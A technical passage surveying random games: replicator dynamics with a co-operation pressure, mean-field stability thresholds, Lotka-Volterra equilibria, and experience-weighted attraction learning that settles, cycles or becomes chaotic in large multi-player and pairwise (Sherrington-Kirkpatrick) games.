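- If it falls exponentially or faster, as for normal and uniform payoffs, the average number of two-action ESSs grows without limit, and the chance of at least one tends to one.
- If it falls more slowly, as for Cauchy and lognormal payoffs, the average tends to 1/2 and the chance of at least one to 39 per cent.

With such heavy tails, a few extreme payoffs are far larger than the rest. The upper-right boundary then usually has a single edge, between the highest point and the one furthest to the right. That edge has an even chance of passing the first test, which gives the average of 1/2. In 78 per cent of these games, there is an ESS with one or two actions. Hart and colleagues conjecture that mixtures of three actions add another 1/3 to the average number of ESSs and that larger mixtures add nothing. If so, 84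 per cent of these games would have an ESS.

For normal payoffs, the average number of two-action ESSs grows only like √(log N). At N = 100, the boundary has about 2.2 edges on average, so there are about 1.1 two-action ESSs per game, and roughly a third of games have none.

These results show that stable points exist, but not that a population starting with all N actions in use would reach one. To find out whether it would, we have to follow the dynamics of many actions at once.

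### A limit on each action

Physicists usually study a replicator equation with one extra term. *Replica Symmetry Breaking in the Random Replicant Model* credits the model to S. Diederich and M. Opper. For a single population it is

dx_i/dt = x_i (Σ_j a_ij x_j − 2u x_i − f),

where f is again the average payoff, now including the extra term. The scaling is that of the Gaussian ensemble: the shares add up to N and the payoffs have variance 1/N. The number u is the co-operation pressure that Galla also uses in counting equilibria. When u is large, an action that becomes common loses most of its payoff, and all the shares stay close to one. When u is small, the random payoffs dominate and a few actions take over.

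In a single population, the term −2u x_i is still part of an ordinary game. It subtracts 2u from every diagonal entry of the two-player payoff matrix, so an individual who meets someone using the same action loses 2u.

Without the term, the population in a zero-sum game circles, but for any positive u it converges to a unique equilibrium. The term also removes the two-action ESSs. In a mixture of two actions, each x_i is about N/2, so the term lowers each action's payoff by about uN, while the random payoffs contribute only about √N. In a large game, almost any unused action could then invade.

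### Dynamical mean-field theory

The equation describes N shares that all influence one another. Dynamical mean-field theory replaces them with a single representative share. One way to see how this works is to add a new action, numbered 0, to a population that already has many.

The new action earns Σ_j a_0j x_j, and this sum has two parts. The first is what it would earn if the other shares ignored it. The payoffs a_0j have no influence on how the other shares would move in that case, so this part is a sum of many independent random terms. It acts as Gaussian noise η(t). Its values at times t and t′ have covariance

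C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σ_j x_j(t) x_j(t′).

The noise is "coloured", meaning that its values at different times are correlated, because the shares change gradually.

The second part is feedback. The new action changes the payoff of action j by a_j0 x_0, and the share of j responds. Let G(t, t′) be the average response of a share at time t to a small boost in its payoff at an earlier time t′. Then x_j changes by about a_j0 ∫ G(t, t′) x_0(t′) dt′, which changes the new action's payoff by a_0j times that amount. The product a_0j a_j0 averages Γ/N, so summing over N actions gives Γ ∫ G(t, t′) x_0(t′) dt′. Indirect effects through third actions have random signs and cancel when N is large.

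Nothing distinguishes the new action from the others, so every share follows the same equation:

dx/dt = x (η(t) + Γ ∫ G(t, t′) x(t′) dt′ − 2u x − f(t)).

For the equation to be self-consistent, the covariance of the noise must equal the average of x(t)x(t′) over many solutions, G must equal the average response of those solutions, and f(t) must keep the average share at one. There is no feedback at Γ = 0. An action's success changes the population in its favour when Γ is positive and against it when Γ is negative.

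Galla derives this equation with generating functionals, which treat whole trajectories statistically. *Rank abundance relations in evolutionary dynamics of random replicators* (2008) outlines the steps. They resemble Berg and Weigt's calculation, but the delta functions select trajectories of the original equations rather than equilibria, and the saddle point fixes functions of time, such as C and G, rather than a few totals. The method works for every Γ because, unlike the replica trick, it doesn't need a quantity that always increases. Galla describes the reduction to one representative share as exact in the limit of large N.

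### Solving for the resting point

The self-consistent equation is still too hard to solve in general. Galla therefore assumes that every share settles to a constant, that the effects of disturbances eventually die out, and that the population forgets where it started. The noise then becomes a fixed number √q z for each action, where z is a standard normal variable and q is the average of x². The feedback becomes Γχx, where χ is the total response to a permanent boost in payoff. An action survives if its random payoff exceeds f, and its share is

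x = max(0, √q z − f) / (2u − Γχ).

Three conditions determine the unknowns f, q and χ. The average of x must be one, and the average of x² must be q. A permanent boost of size h raises the share of every surviving action by h/(2u − Γχ) and leaves extinct actions at zero, so χ = φ/(2u − Γχ), where φ is the fraction of actions that survive.

To solve them, let Δ = −f/√q. The second condition then becomes (2u − Γχ)² = the average of max(0, z + Δ)². For example, if Γ = 0 and Δ = 0.471, this average is one, so u = 0.5. The surviving share is the probability that z exceeds −0.471, which is 68 per cent.

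The table gives the solutions at u = 1, along with the value of u below which the resting point is unstable.

| Γ | Actions that survive at u = 1 | Average payoff at u = 1 | Unstable below u = |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99% | −2.40 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 98% | −2.21 | 0.177 |
| 0 | 96% | −1.98 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | 92% | −1.69 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 84% | −1.29 | 0.707 |

The payoffs are negative because they include the loss from the limiting term. As Γ rises, fewer actions survive but they earn more, as Berg and Weigt also found in typical Nash equilibria. Galla simulated 50 random games with 300 actions each and found near-perfect agreement with the predicted q on the stable side of the threshold.

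### Where the resting point becomes unstable

To test stability, Galla adds a weak random disturbance to the payoffs. If the disturbance is slow, each surviving action's share changes by 1/(2u − Γχ) = χ/φ times the disturbance. Only a fraction φ of the actions survive and respond, so a disturbance with mean square one produces changes in the shares with mean square φ(χ/φ)² = χ²/φ. These changes alter everyone's payoffs and so act as a new disturbance. Each round of this feedback multiplies the mean square by R = χ²/φ. The mean squares from all rounds add up to R + R² + R³ + …, which is finite only if R is below one, in which case it equals R/(1 − R).

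At Γ = 0, the total is 0.32 for u = 1, 2.1 for u = 0.5 and 7.3 for u = 0.4. It becomes infinite at u = 0.354. For general Γ, R reaches one when f = 0. Half the actions then survive, and χ and 2u − Γχ both equal 1/√2. The threshold is therefore

u_c = (1 + Γ)/(2√2).

The factor 1 + Γ comes from the feedback. Stability requires the net restraint on each action, 2u − Γχ, to be at least 1/√2. Positive feedback cancels part of the limiting term, so u has to be larger.

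At the threshold, the shares are distributed like √(2π) max(0, z) for every Γ. The weights in the optimal strategy of a large zero-sum game have the same distribution. The two distributions agree because at Γ = −1 the threshold is u = 0, where the game is zero-sum and has no limiting term.

Galla credits the threshold to Opper and Diederich's *Phase-transition and 1/f noise in a game dynamic-model* (1992), while *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* credits it to a 1989 paper by H. Rieger. Opper and Diederich also found that, at the threshold, weak external noise makes the population fluctuate with power inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations are the strongest. A share adjusts at a speed proportional to its size, and the surviving shares range down to zero, so some react extremely slowly.

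The limiting term has to be large to stabilise a big game. In a single population, the critical loss from meeting one's own type, 2u_c, is (1 + Γ)√(N/2) times the standard deviation of the random payoffs. With independent payoffs (Γ = 0), this is about 7 standard deviations for N = 100 and 71 for N = 10,000. Without this penalty, a random game is in the unstable regime for every Γ above −1.

### Past the threshold

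Galla ran pairs of simulations with the same payoffs but different random starting shares. The two runs in a pair ended in the same state when u was above the threshold u_c and in different states when it was below, except at Γ = −1, where there is no threshold at positive u.

Below u_c, the population's behavior depends on Γ. With identical payoffs (Γ = 1), the average payoff can't fall, so the population still settles. But the average payoff now has many local maxima, and the starting shares determine which one the population reaches. The simpler assumption of replica symmetry fails in this case, so *Replica Symmetry Breaking in the Random Replicant Model* uses a version of the replica method that allows solutions to form clusters.

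For Γ between −1 and 1, the shares typically keep fluctuating. In Galla's simulation with 500 actions and Γ = 0, the shares are constant at u = 1 but vary continually at u = 0.2. *Replicator dynamics* (Opper and Diederich, 1999) reports that actions that have almost died out can recover. An action that does badly against the current population may do well once the population has changed.

Galla's theory explains why identical payoffs are a special case. The resting point becomes unstable when χ²/φ reaches one, and lasting memory of the starting point becomes possible when Γχ²/φ reaches one. With identical payoffs (Γ = 1), both happen together, and many resting points replace the single one. At lower Γ, the resting point becomes unstable before the memory condition is met, so the mean-field solution gives no new resting points.

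The evidence for persistent fluctuation is less precise than the evidence for the threshold. The size of the fluctuations Galla measured depended on the number of actions, the length of the run and the measurement period. He couldn't tell whether their apparent decrease as u approached zero was real.

When individuals interact three at a time, the loss of stability can be more drastic. The threshold is still proportional to 1 + Γ when Γ is below about 0.7. Above that, the equations for the resting point stop having solutions before the point becomes unstable, at u = 2.03 when Γ = 1. In simulations with up to 200 actions, the number of survivors below this value of u did not grow with N. With pairwise interactions, the number of survivors stays proportional to N for any positive u.

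### Two populations with a limiting term

Galla extended the theory to two populations by subtracting 2u x_i from the payoff of each of Row's actions and 2u y_j from the payoff of each of Column's. The growth of a share then depends on the share itself, so the flow no longer preserves volume and mixed equilibria can be stable. Each population is subject to noise from the other's shares and feedback through the other's responses. If the pressure u is the same in both, the equations reduce to those for one population, and the threshold is again (1 + Γ)/(2√2).

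The number of Nash equilibria also changes at this threshold. Above it there is one, and the replicator dynamics converge to it. Below it there are exponentially many, and the populations don't behave like a typical one. Galla compared the concentration of shares in simulations of games with 500 actions per population to that in equilibria the Lemke-Howson algorithm found for games with 50 actions. The two agreed above the threshold and differed below it. The comparison is rough because the games differ in size and the algorithm doesn't sample equilibria evenly.

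Setting u = 0 gives the ordinary two-player ensemble, which is unstable for every Γ above −1 and on the edge of stability at Γ = −1. This is compatible with the fact that 63 per cent of large games with independent payoffs have a strict pure equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable. The theory describes populations that start with all their actions in comparable use, and it takes the limit of many actions before the limit of long times. A population with a finite number of actions could still reach a pure equilibrium eventually, but the theory doesn't predict how often this happens or how long it takes.

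### Lotka-Volterra equations and their equilibria

Ecologists use a closely related model, the generalised Lotka-Volterra equations, to describe how the abundances of competing species change. If n_i is the abundance of species i, then

dn_i/dt = n_i (1 − n_i − Σ_j α_ij n_j).

The interactions α_ij are random with standard deviation σ/√N, and Γ is the correlation between α_ij and α_ji. Dividing each abundance by the average abundance gives shares x_i that add up to N. These shares obey the replicator equation with u = 1/(2σ) and time rescaled by a factor that depends on the average abundance. The mean interaction affects every species' growth equally, so it drops out of the equation for the shares. Results about ecosystems therefore carry over to games in a single population, and the threshold u_c becomes σ_c = √2/(1 + Γ).

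The *Fragile vs robust* paper counts the equilibria of this model for Γ between 0 and 1 and distinguishes two kinds of stability. An equilibrium is uninvadable if no missing species could grow after a few of its members arrived. In the corresponding game, no unused action then earns more than the average, so the equilibrium is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is internally stable if the species already present return to it after a small disturbance. A population can settle permanently only at an equilibrium with both properties.

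Internal stability limits the share of species that can coexist in a large system to at most 1/(σ²(1 + Γ)²), or 4u²/(1 + Γ)² in terms of the co-operation pressure. At the threshold, the limit equals the share that survives, which is one half. At Γ = 0 and u = 0.1, the limit is 4 per cent. It approaches zero as u does, which is consistent with the finding that some random games without a limiting term have stable mixtures of just two actions.

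Exponentially many equilibria already exist on the stable side of the threshold, and some are internally stable. But only one equilibrium can't be invaded, and the dynamics converge to it. Having many equilibria therefore doesn't by itself make the outcome unpredictable.

Past the threshold, the number of uninvadable equilibria also becomes exponential, and the paper distinguishes two regimes. In the fragile regime, none of these equilibria is internally stable. In the robust regime, exponentially many equilibria are both uninvadable and internally stable. A numerical fit puts the boundary between them at Γ ≈ 0.549 + 0.318/σ, so only the fragile regime occurs when Γ is below about 0.55. At Γ = 0.8, the single equilibrium loses stability at σ = 0.79, and the robust regime begins at σ ≈ 1.27. At Γ = 1 there is no fragile regime, which is consistent with the average payoff having many local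 maxima.

These are quenched rates, and they depend on assuming replica symmetry. *Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations with random, non-reciprocal interactions* (2022) found that the typical and average numbers of equilibria differ when interactions are independent, and that unstable equilibria dominate.

The population may fluctuate differently in the two regimes. In the fragile regime, it may approach an internally stable state and stay near it until a missing species invades. This fits earlier work by T. Arnoulx de Pirey and G. Bunin on independent interactions, in which species kept moving between an abundant group and a rare group, and the abundant group was small enough to be internally stable. In the robust regime there are many equilibria, but their number doesn't show whether the population reaches any of them. In a related family of models with non-reciprocal interactions, researchers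 found that equilibria may account for much of the chaotic motion, but that these are not the most numerous kind.

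## Learning with memory loss: fixed points, cycles and chaos

Under the replicator equation, a payoff from long ago counts as much as the latest one. People forget, and the learning rules economists fit to laboratory data usually allow for this. In Galla and Farmer's simulations of large random games, players with short memories settled on fixed strategies, while the strategies of players with long memories often cycled or changed chaotically.

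### Experience-weighted attraction

Galla and Farmer use a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a learning rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999. Each player keeps a score for every action, called its attraction. At each step Row updates the attractions by

Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α) Q_i(t) + Σ_j a_ij y_j(t),

and plays action i with probability

x_i(t) = exp(β Q_i(t)) / Σ_k exp(β Q_k(t)).

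Column does the same with its own payoffs. The rate of forgetting, α, is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in about 69 steps. The intensity of choice is β. At β = 0, players ignore the attractions and choose at random, and when β is very large, they almost always choose the action with the highest attraction.

Galla and Farmer simplify the general rule in two ways. Their players learn as much from the payoffs that unused actions would have earned as from the payoffs they received. They also learn from average payoffs against the opponent's mixed strategy, as if they played the game very many times between updates, which makes the learning deterministic.

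If α and β are both small, strategies change little from one step to the next, and the rule becomes a differential equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (Σ_j a_ij y_j − (α/β) ln x_i − ρ),

where ρ keeps the probabilities adding up to a constant. At α = 0 the logarithm drops out, ρ becomes the average payoff, and this is the replicator equation for two populations. When α is positive, the logarithm pulls players back towards using all their actions equally. It grows without limit as an action becomes rare, so no action ever dies out, unlike in the replicator model with a co-operation pressure.

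In this limit, behaviour in a given game depends on α and β only through the memory-loss ratio α/β.

### Why the fixed points are not Nash equilibria

At a fixed point every probability has stopped changing, so the bracket in the equation is zero for each action. It follows that

x_i = exp((β/α) f_i) / Σ_k exp((β/α) f_k),

where f_i is the payoff of action i against the opponent's strategy. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. Players use better actions more often, but they use all of them. In a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same. A fixed point with positive α can therefore be a Nash equilibrium only if all N actions earn the same, in which case the player uses them equally. Almost no random game has such an equilibrium.

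The small game from the first section has three Nash equilibria. At α/β = 1, learning has only one fixed point, where Column plays Left 10 per cent of the time and Row plays Top 17 per cent of the time, even though Top earns Row only 0.31 and Bottom earns 1.90. At α/β = 0.1, there are three fixed points, each very close to one of the Nash equilibria.

Sanders and colleagues interpret the difference in terms of players' beliefs. Players who discount old payoffs act as if their opponents' behaviour keeps changing, which would make recent experience a better guide than older experience. The fixed points approach Nash equilibria as α/β tends to zero, but in large games learning is also least likely to settle when α/β is low.

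### Two players with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer simulated games with N = 50 and β = 0.01, for values of Γ from −1 to 0. They left out positive Γ because they expected competitive games to be more realistic. Each player's 50 probabilities must add up to a constant, so the state of play has 98 dimensions.

In the logarithmic coordinates of the previous section, the replicator flow preserves volume, but memory loss makes volumes shrink at a constant rate. Play can then converge to a mixed fixed point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor, where play never repeats and small differences grow. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield had already found cycles and chaotic attractors in a version of rock-paper-scissors. In that game, reducing one player's memory loss typically made a cycle double its period repeatedly until it became chaotic.

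Galla and Farmer told these outcomes apart by computing Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. Each of the 98 dimensions has one, and a positive exponent indicates chaos. The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe the motion. The estimate is the number of exponents that can be added, from the largest down, before the total becomes negative, plus the sum of those exponents divided by the size of the next one. For example, exponents of 0.2, 0 and −0.5 give a dimension of 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4.

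Learning usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum or players forgot quickly. It cycled or became chaotic when payoffs were close to independent and memories were long. In some games, learning followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point. In the most chaotic example, an action could be very likely at one time and have a probability of 10^(−72) at another.

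Galla and Farmer found the highest dimension at Γ ≈ −0.6 with α close to zero, but could not explain why. They discarded runs whose estimated dimension had not stabilised after a million steps. When the dimension was very high, only a small fraction of runs passed this test, so the largest values come from few games. The dimension tended to rise with N, but they could not tell whether it has a limit.

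Galla and Farmer also used dynamical mean-field theory to calculate where the fixed point becomes unstable as N tends to infinity. The critical α/β is zero at Γ = −1, so any memory loss stabilises the fixed point in a two-player zero-sum game. It rises to √e, or about 1.65, at Γ = 0. With β = 0.01, the critical α is then 0.0165, and a payoff loses half its weight in about 42 steps.

To check the boundary, they took ten games at each Γ and lowered α/β until more than half of them failed to settle within 15,000 steps. The boundary they found this way agreed very well with the theory. On the stable side, the predicted distribution of probabilities also matched simulations.

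### Bursts in the payoffs

In the chaotic regime, the players' total payoff changes in bursts separated by quiet periods. Economists call this pattern clustered volatility and observe it in share and currency prices. Sanders and colleagues found that the pattern is stronger in games with more than two players. They conjecture that it arises because an action can go almost unused for a long time and then become common.

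Galla and Farmer suggest that clustered volatility in markets may be a generic feature of complicated games. However, extreme changes are far more common in markets than in their simulations. The probability of a large change falls exponentially with its size in the simulations, but follows a power law in markets. Sanders and colleagues suggest in a preprint that the difference arises because traders' memories differ in length, but they had not tested this. Many chaotic systems, including turbulent fluids, alternate between quiet and violent periods, so clustering alone is weak evidence that markets work like these games.

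Galla and Farmer also conjecture that some games are impossible to learn with any method. A player could forecast an opponent who follows a simple cycle, but forecasting high-dimensional chaos from past play would take an impractical amount of data. Their simulations don't test this conjecture, because every player in them uses the same rule. The closest general result is a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, cited in *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). It shows that no learning dynamics in which players ignore one another's payoffs converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, but not how often such dynamics fail in typical games.

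### More than two players

Sanders and colleagues extended the study to p players. They found the same kinds of behaviour as in two-player games:

| Payoffs | Large α/β | Small α/β |
|---|---|---|
| Γ < 0 | one fixed point | mostly chaos, with limit cycles near the boundary |
| Γ slightly positive | one fixed point | often limit cycles |
| Γ well above 0 | one fixed point | many fixed points, with the start deciding among them |

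One set of examples had three players with 20 actions each, Γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05. Play settled quickly at α = 0.1, followed a long cycle at α = 0.038 and was weakly chaotic at α = 0.037. At α = 0.01, play was chaotic in many dimensions, and the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10^20.

For the theory, they reduce the game to one representative share, as in the previous section. At Γ = 0 there is no feedback, and the calculation is short. Let r = β/α, scale each player's probabilities to add up to N, and let q be the average squared share. Each action's payoff depends on the strategies of p − 1 opponents and has variance q^(p−1) across actions. At a fixed point, ln x equals r times this payoff plus a constant, so it is normally distributed with variance s = r²q^(p−1). The average share is one, which implies q = e^s, and therefore

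r² = s e^(−(p−1)s).

The stability test from the previous section also works here. A slow, random disturbance to the payoffs, with mean square one, changes a share x by rx times the disturbance, so the changes have mean square r²q. Each opponent's changes then affect a player's payoffs with mean square r²q × q^(p−2), and there are p − 1 opponents, so each round of feedback multiplies the mean square by (p − 1)s. The disturbance dies out only if s is below 1/(p − 1). Setting s to this value gives the critical ratio

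α/β = √(e(p − 1)).

For smaller α/β, the fixed-point equation has no solution.

| Players | Critical α/β at Γ = 0 | Actions with the same concentration if used equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 37% of N |
| 3 | 2.33 | 61% of N |
| 10 | 4.95 | 89% of N |

The unstable range of α/β therefore grows with the number of players. A figure caption in the published paper gives the opposite trend, but this contradicts the formula and the main text. The last column shows that the fixed point is close to uniform play when it becomes unstable, and even closer with more players.

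As p grows, the boundary also becomes the same for every Γ between −1 and 0, so zero-sum games lose their special stability. With two players, learning in zero-sum games converges for any positive α, but with three or more it fails to converge over a range of α/β. One reason is that the zero-sum condition is much less restrictive with three players. We can make any two-player game zero-sum by adding a third player who has no influence and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs, and if the original two players cycle, they will still cycle.

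Sanders and colleagues tested the boundary in games with two, three, four and five players, who had N = 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions each, respectively. Each game has about 5,000 payoffs, close to the most they could handle. They ran the dynamics from 500 starting points for each set of parameters. The theory fitted well for two players with 50 actions. For five players with four actions, the predicted boundary was at larger α/β than in the simulations, so the theory overstated how often learning fails. They attribute this discrepancy to the small number of actions, and in two-player games the fit improved as N increased.

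### Is chaos the norm with many players?

Sanders and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that complex behaviour, exemplified by chaos, "is the norm for complicated games with many players". Their preprint had the more cautious "may be the norm", which fits the evidence better.

The theory predicts when a fixed point becomes unstable, but not whether learning then cycles or becomes chaotic. It also covers only negative Γ and the limit Γ = 0, although with ten players Γ can be as high as 9. The evidence for chaos comes from simulations with at most five players, in which any run that had not reached a fixed point or a cycle after 500,000 steps was counted as chaotic. Sanders and colleagues report that Lyapunov exponents confirmed most of these cases, but they do not present the exponents. A direct test with ten players and 50 actions each would need about 10^18 payoffs.

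The conclusion also depends on how payoffs scale with the size of the game. When opponents mix over more outcomes, the expected payoffs of different actions move closer together, so Sanders and colleagues multiply β by N^((p−1)/2) to compensate. A fixed β on their scale therefore describes players who become far more sensitive to payoffs as the game gets larger.

We can undo this scaling to find the threshold for payoffs of variance one. The fixed point is then unstable at Γ = 0 only if

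β/α > N^((p−1)/2) / √(e(p − 1)).

| Players | Critical β/α, N = 10 | Critical β/α, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 21 |
| 10 | about 6,400 | about 8.9 million |

For players with a given β/α, adding opponents makes the fixed point more stable. Even for the four game sizes that Sanders and colleagues simulated, the formula gives critical values between 4.3 and 5.1, with no trend. The unstable region in their diagrams therefore grows almost entirely because of how β is scaled.

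This conversion is a calculation from the scaling they state, and neither they nor Galla and Farmer tested it in simulations. It applies only to the near-uniform fixed point. If a ten-player game with ten actions each has a strict pure equilibrium, players with β/α = 100 also have a stable fixed point very close to that equilibrium, because each player's best action there usually has a large enough payoff advantage that the player chooses it almost every time. The outcome of learning would then depend on the players' starting strategies.

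Near-uniform play is also almost an equilibrium in such a game, in the sense that no player can gain much by leaving it. At the threshold, switching to the best action would typically raise a player's payoff by about 0.00006 with ten players and ten actions, compared with about 0.3 with two players and 50 actions.

The scaling that Sanders and colleagues use is suitable for studying how players respond to the payoff differences they face, however small, while payoffs of variance one are suitable for studying what happens when the same people join a larger game. Claiming that chaos is the norm among real players would require evidence that their sensitivity to payoffs rises steeply with the size of the game.

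### When each player meets only a few others

In the ensemble of Sanders and colleagues, every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2023) instead places players on a network, where each plays a separate random two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The players use Q-learning, which has the same continuous-time equation as EWA, with an "exploration rate" in place of α/β.

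They found that stability depends on the number of neighbours, k, not on the total number of players. At Γ = 0, their condition gives a critical ratio of √(ek), which matches the formula of Sanders and colleagues when every player is connected to every other. In simulations with 50 actions per player, adding players widened the unstable range in a fully connected network but left the stability boundary unchanged in a ring, where each player has two neighbours.

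Converting to payoffs of variance one has a much smaller effect here, because each payoff depends on only one opponent. The critical β/α becomes √(N/(ek)), which falls as players gain neighbours. More opponents do make learning less stable in these games, because each adds a payoff of the same size. If total payoffs have variance one instead, k cancels and the threshold is √(N/e), as in a two-player game.

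Leonte and colleagues assumed that every pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game, and proved that learning converges to a unique fixed point if α/β exceeds the product of two numbers. The first measures how much neighbours' interests coincide, and the second measures how densely the network connects the players. In their simulations, learning converged with as many as 200 players when each had few neighbours. If each pair's game is zero-sum, the first number is zero, so any positive memory loss guarantees convergence. This guarantee does not apply to the zero-sum games of Sanders and colleagues, in which payoffs cancel only when summed over all the players.

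### How fast people forget

Galla and Farmer compare their boundary with values that economists fitted to laboratory experiments. Pooling the experiments gives α/β ≈ 0.03, though the ratio varies considerably between games. The pooled value is far below 1.65, and they suggest that people in games that are not zero-sum may well learn in or near the chaotic regime.

One weakness of the comparison is that the experiments used games with few actions, and people might learn differently in larger ones. Another is that β is measured per unit of payoff, so a ratio of 0.03 means little unless we know how widely the payoffs vary. If the payoffs had variance one and Γ were zero, the fixed point would be unstable under the converted formula for two players with up to about 3,000 actions each. For three players the limit would be 77 actions, and for ten players only three, although a theory for large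 N is unreliable for games that small.

Galla and Farmer also assume that players add up past payoffs (κ = 1). In the general rule, κ can be as low as 0, where players average them. Fitted values of κ range from 0.15 to 0.99. Lowering κ has the same effect on learning as lowering β, so at κ = 0.15 the effective memory-loss ratio could be more than five times the fitted one.

Some experiments do show people cycling. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles. Frey and Goldstone attribute the cycles to players reasoning about one another's reasoning. They chose a game that encourages such reasoning, and EWA leaves it out. The experiment therefore shows that human play need not settle, but it doesn't test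 EWA in typical large games.

Other learning rules might also behave differently. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer later compared six rules, and Sanders and colleagues say the results agree with their own.

### Two players with two actions

Two-by-two games are small enough to classify completely. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, did this for EWA and found that the outcome depends on the pattern of best responses. If players forget quickly or payoffs differ little, learning converges to a mixture near the centre, where both actions are about equally likely. Otherwise there are three cases:

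- In games with one pure equilibrium, learning converges to a fixed point close to it.
- In games with two pure equilibria, learning converges to a fixed point close to one of them. Which one can depend on the start.
- In games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, each best response leads to another in a cycle. Learning may then follow a limit cycle or become chaotic.

Most random two-by-two games belong to the first group, whatever the payoff correlation.

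| Γ | One pure equilibrium | Two | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Even at Γ = −1, learning can cycle in only a third of games. Pangallo and colleagues conjecture that fixed points become unstable more often as the number of actions grows. This would reconcile their results with the widespread chaos that Galla and Farmer found at N = 50.

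The cycles in two-by-two games also have a different cause. Players change their strategies in large steps and overshoot. Under the condition that Pangallo and colleagues derive, the half-and-half mixture in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 is stable if β is at most √(2α − α²). At α = 0.1 this means α/β must be at least 0.23, but at α = 0.01 a ratio of 0.07 is enough. As α and β shrink together, which makes the steps smaller, the ratio needed for stability tends to zero.

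In continuous time, learning can't overshoot, and in a two-by-two game with positive memory loss it always settles. The state has only two dimensions, and memory loss makes every area shrink. A closed cycle is impossible because the flow would map the area inside it onto itself, leaving its size unchanged. In higher dimensions a cycle doesn't enclose a region, so shrinking volumes are compatible with cycles and chaos. The instability that Galla and Farmer found also appears in the continuous-time theory, so it doesn't depend on large steps.

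Large steps can produce chaos even in games that economists regard as predictable. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) studies a large population choosing between two options that become worse as more people use them. With full memory, learning can become chaotic as β increases. Memory loss can prevent this chaos when everyone learns in the same way.

Pangallo and colleagues also let players update after every round, using the action their opponent happened to choose. This made the boundaries between types of behaviour less sharp, but chaos still occurred when α was small. They propose an experimental test for games with no pure equilibrium. If players have settled on a mixture, their successive choices should be unrelated, but if their strategies are cycling, each choice should help predict the next few.

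## Many players with two actions each

Sanders and colleagues could simulate general games with only a few players, but games with many more players are manageable if the players interact in pairs. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023) introduced one such game in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* and named it the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) game, after a model of disordered magnets in physics.

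In each round, each of p players chooses S_i = +1 or S_i = −1, such as buying or selling a share, and uses that action against everyone else. Player i's payoff is

S_i Σ_j J_ij S_j.

Player i gains by matching player j if J_ij is positive, and by choosing the other action if it is negative. The J_ij are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/p, and stay fixed during play. Γ is the correlation between J_ij and J_ji. At Γ = 1, the two players in a pair either both want to match or both want to differ. At Γ = −1, one wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies.

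### How pairwise payoffs simplify the game

The SK game consists entirely of pairwise games, so the number of payoffs grows only with the square of the number of players. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) calls games of this kind polymatrix games.

| Players | Payoffs in a general two-action game, p2^p | Payoffs if players meet in pairs, 4p(p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
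| 10 | 10,240 | 360 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^32 | 39,600 |

In an SK game, the payoffs at different outcomes are also related. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (2024) represents the outcomes of a two-action game as the corners of a hypercube, with edges between outcomes that differ in one player's action. In the random games of Amiet and colleagues, the payoffs at each corner are independent of those at the others, so one opponent's switch can completely change what a player should do. In an SK game with 100 players, a player's gain from choosing +1 over −1 after one opponent switches has a correlation of 0.98 with the gain before the switch.

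An outcome is a pure equilibrium if every S_i has the same sign as Σ_j J_ij S_j. At Γ = 0 these p conditions are independent and each holds with probability 1/2, so the 2^p outcomes contain one pure equilibrium on average, as in a general game. But reversing everyone's action turns one equilibrium into another, so pure equilibria come in pairs. Since the average is one, at least half of these games have no pure equilibrium.

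When Γ is positive, the average number of pure equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players, p. Garnier-Brun and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work on magnets that gives growth rates per player of 0.122 at Γ = 0.5 and 0.199 at Γ = 1. With 100 players, the average is roughly 200,000 equilibria at Γ = 0.5 and 450 million at Γ = 1. When Γ is negative, the average shrinks exponentially. At Γ = −1 there are no pure equilibria, because every player would earn a positive payoff at a pure equilibrium, but the payoffs always sum to zero.

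### Settling for a good enough payoff

The players in the original SK game learn by a rule close to EWA. They score each action by an average of past payoffs instead of a discounted sum, and they respond to the actions their opponents actually played. Because of the averaging, 1/β plays the role that α/β does in EWA, and α only sets the memory length, which is about 1/α rounds.

Learning works best when interests are fully reciprocal (Γ = 1), memories are long and choices have little randomness. It then converges to a pure equilibrium. These are the average payoffs per player for large p:

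| Outcome at Γ = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone acts at random | 0 |
| Most pure equilibria | 1.01 |
| Result of learning | 1.40 |
| Best possible outcome | 1.53 |

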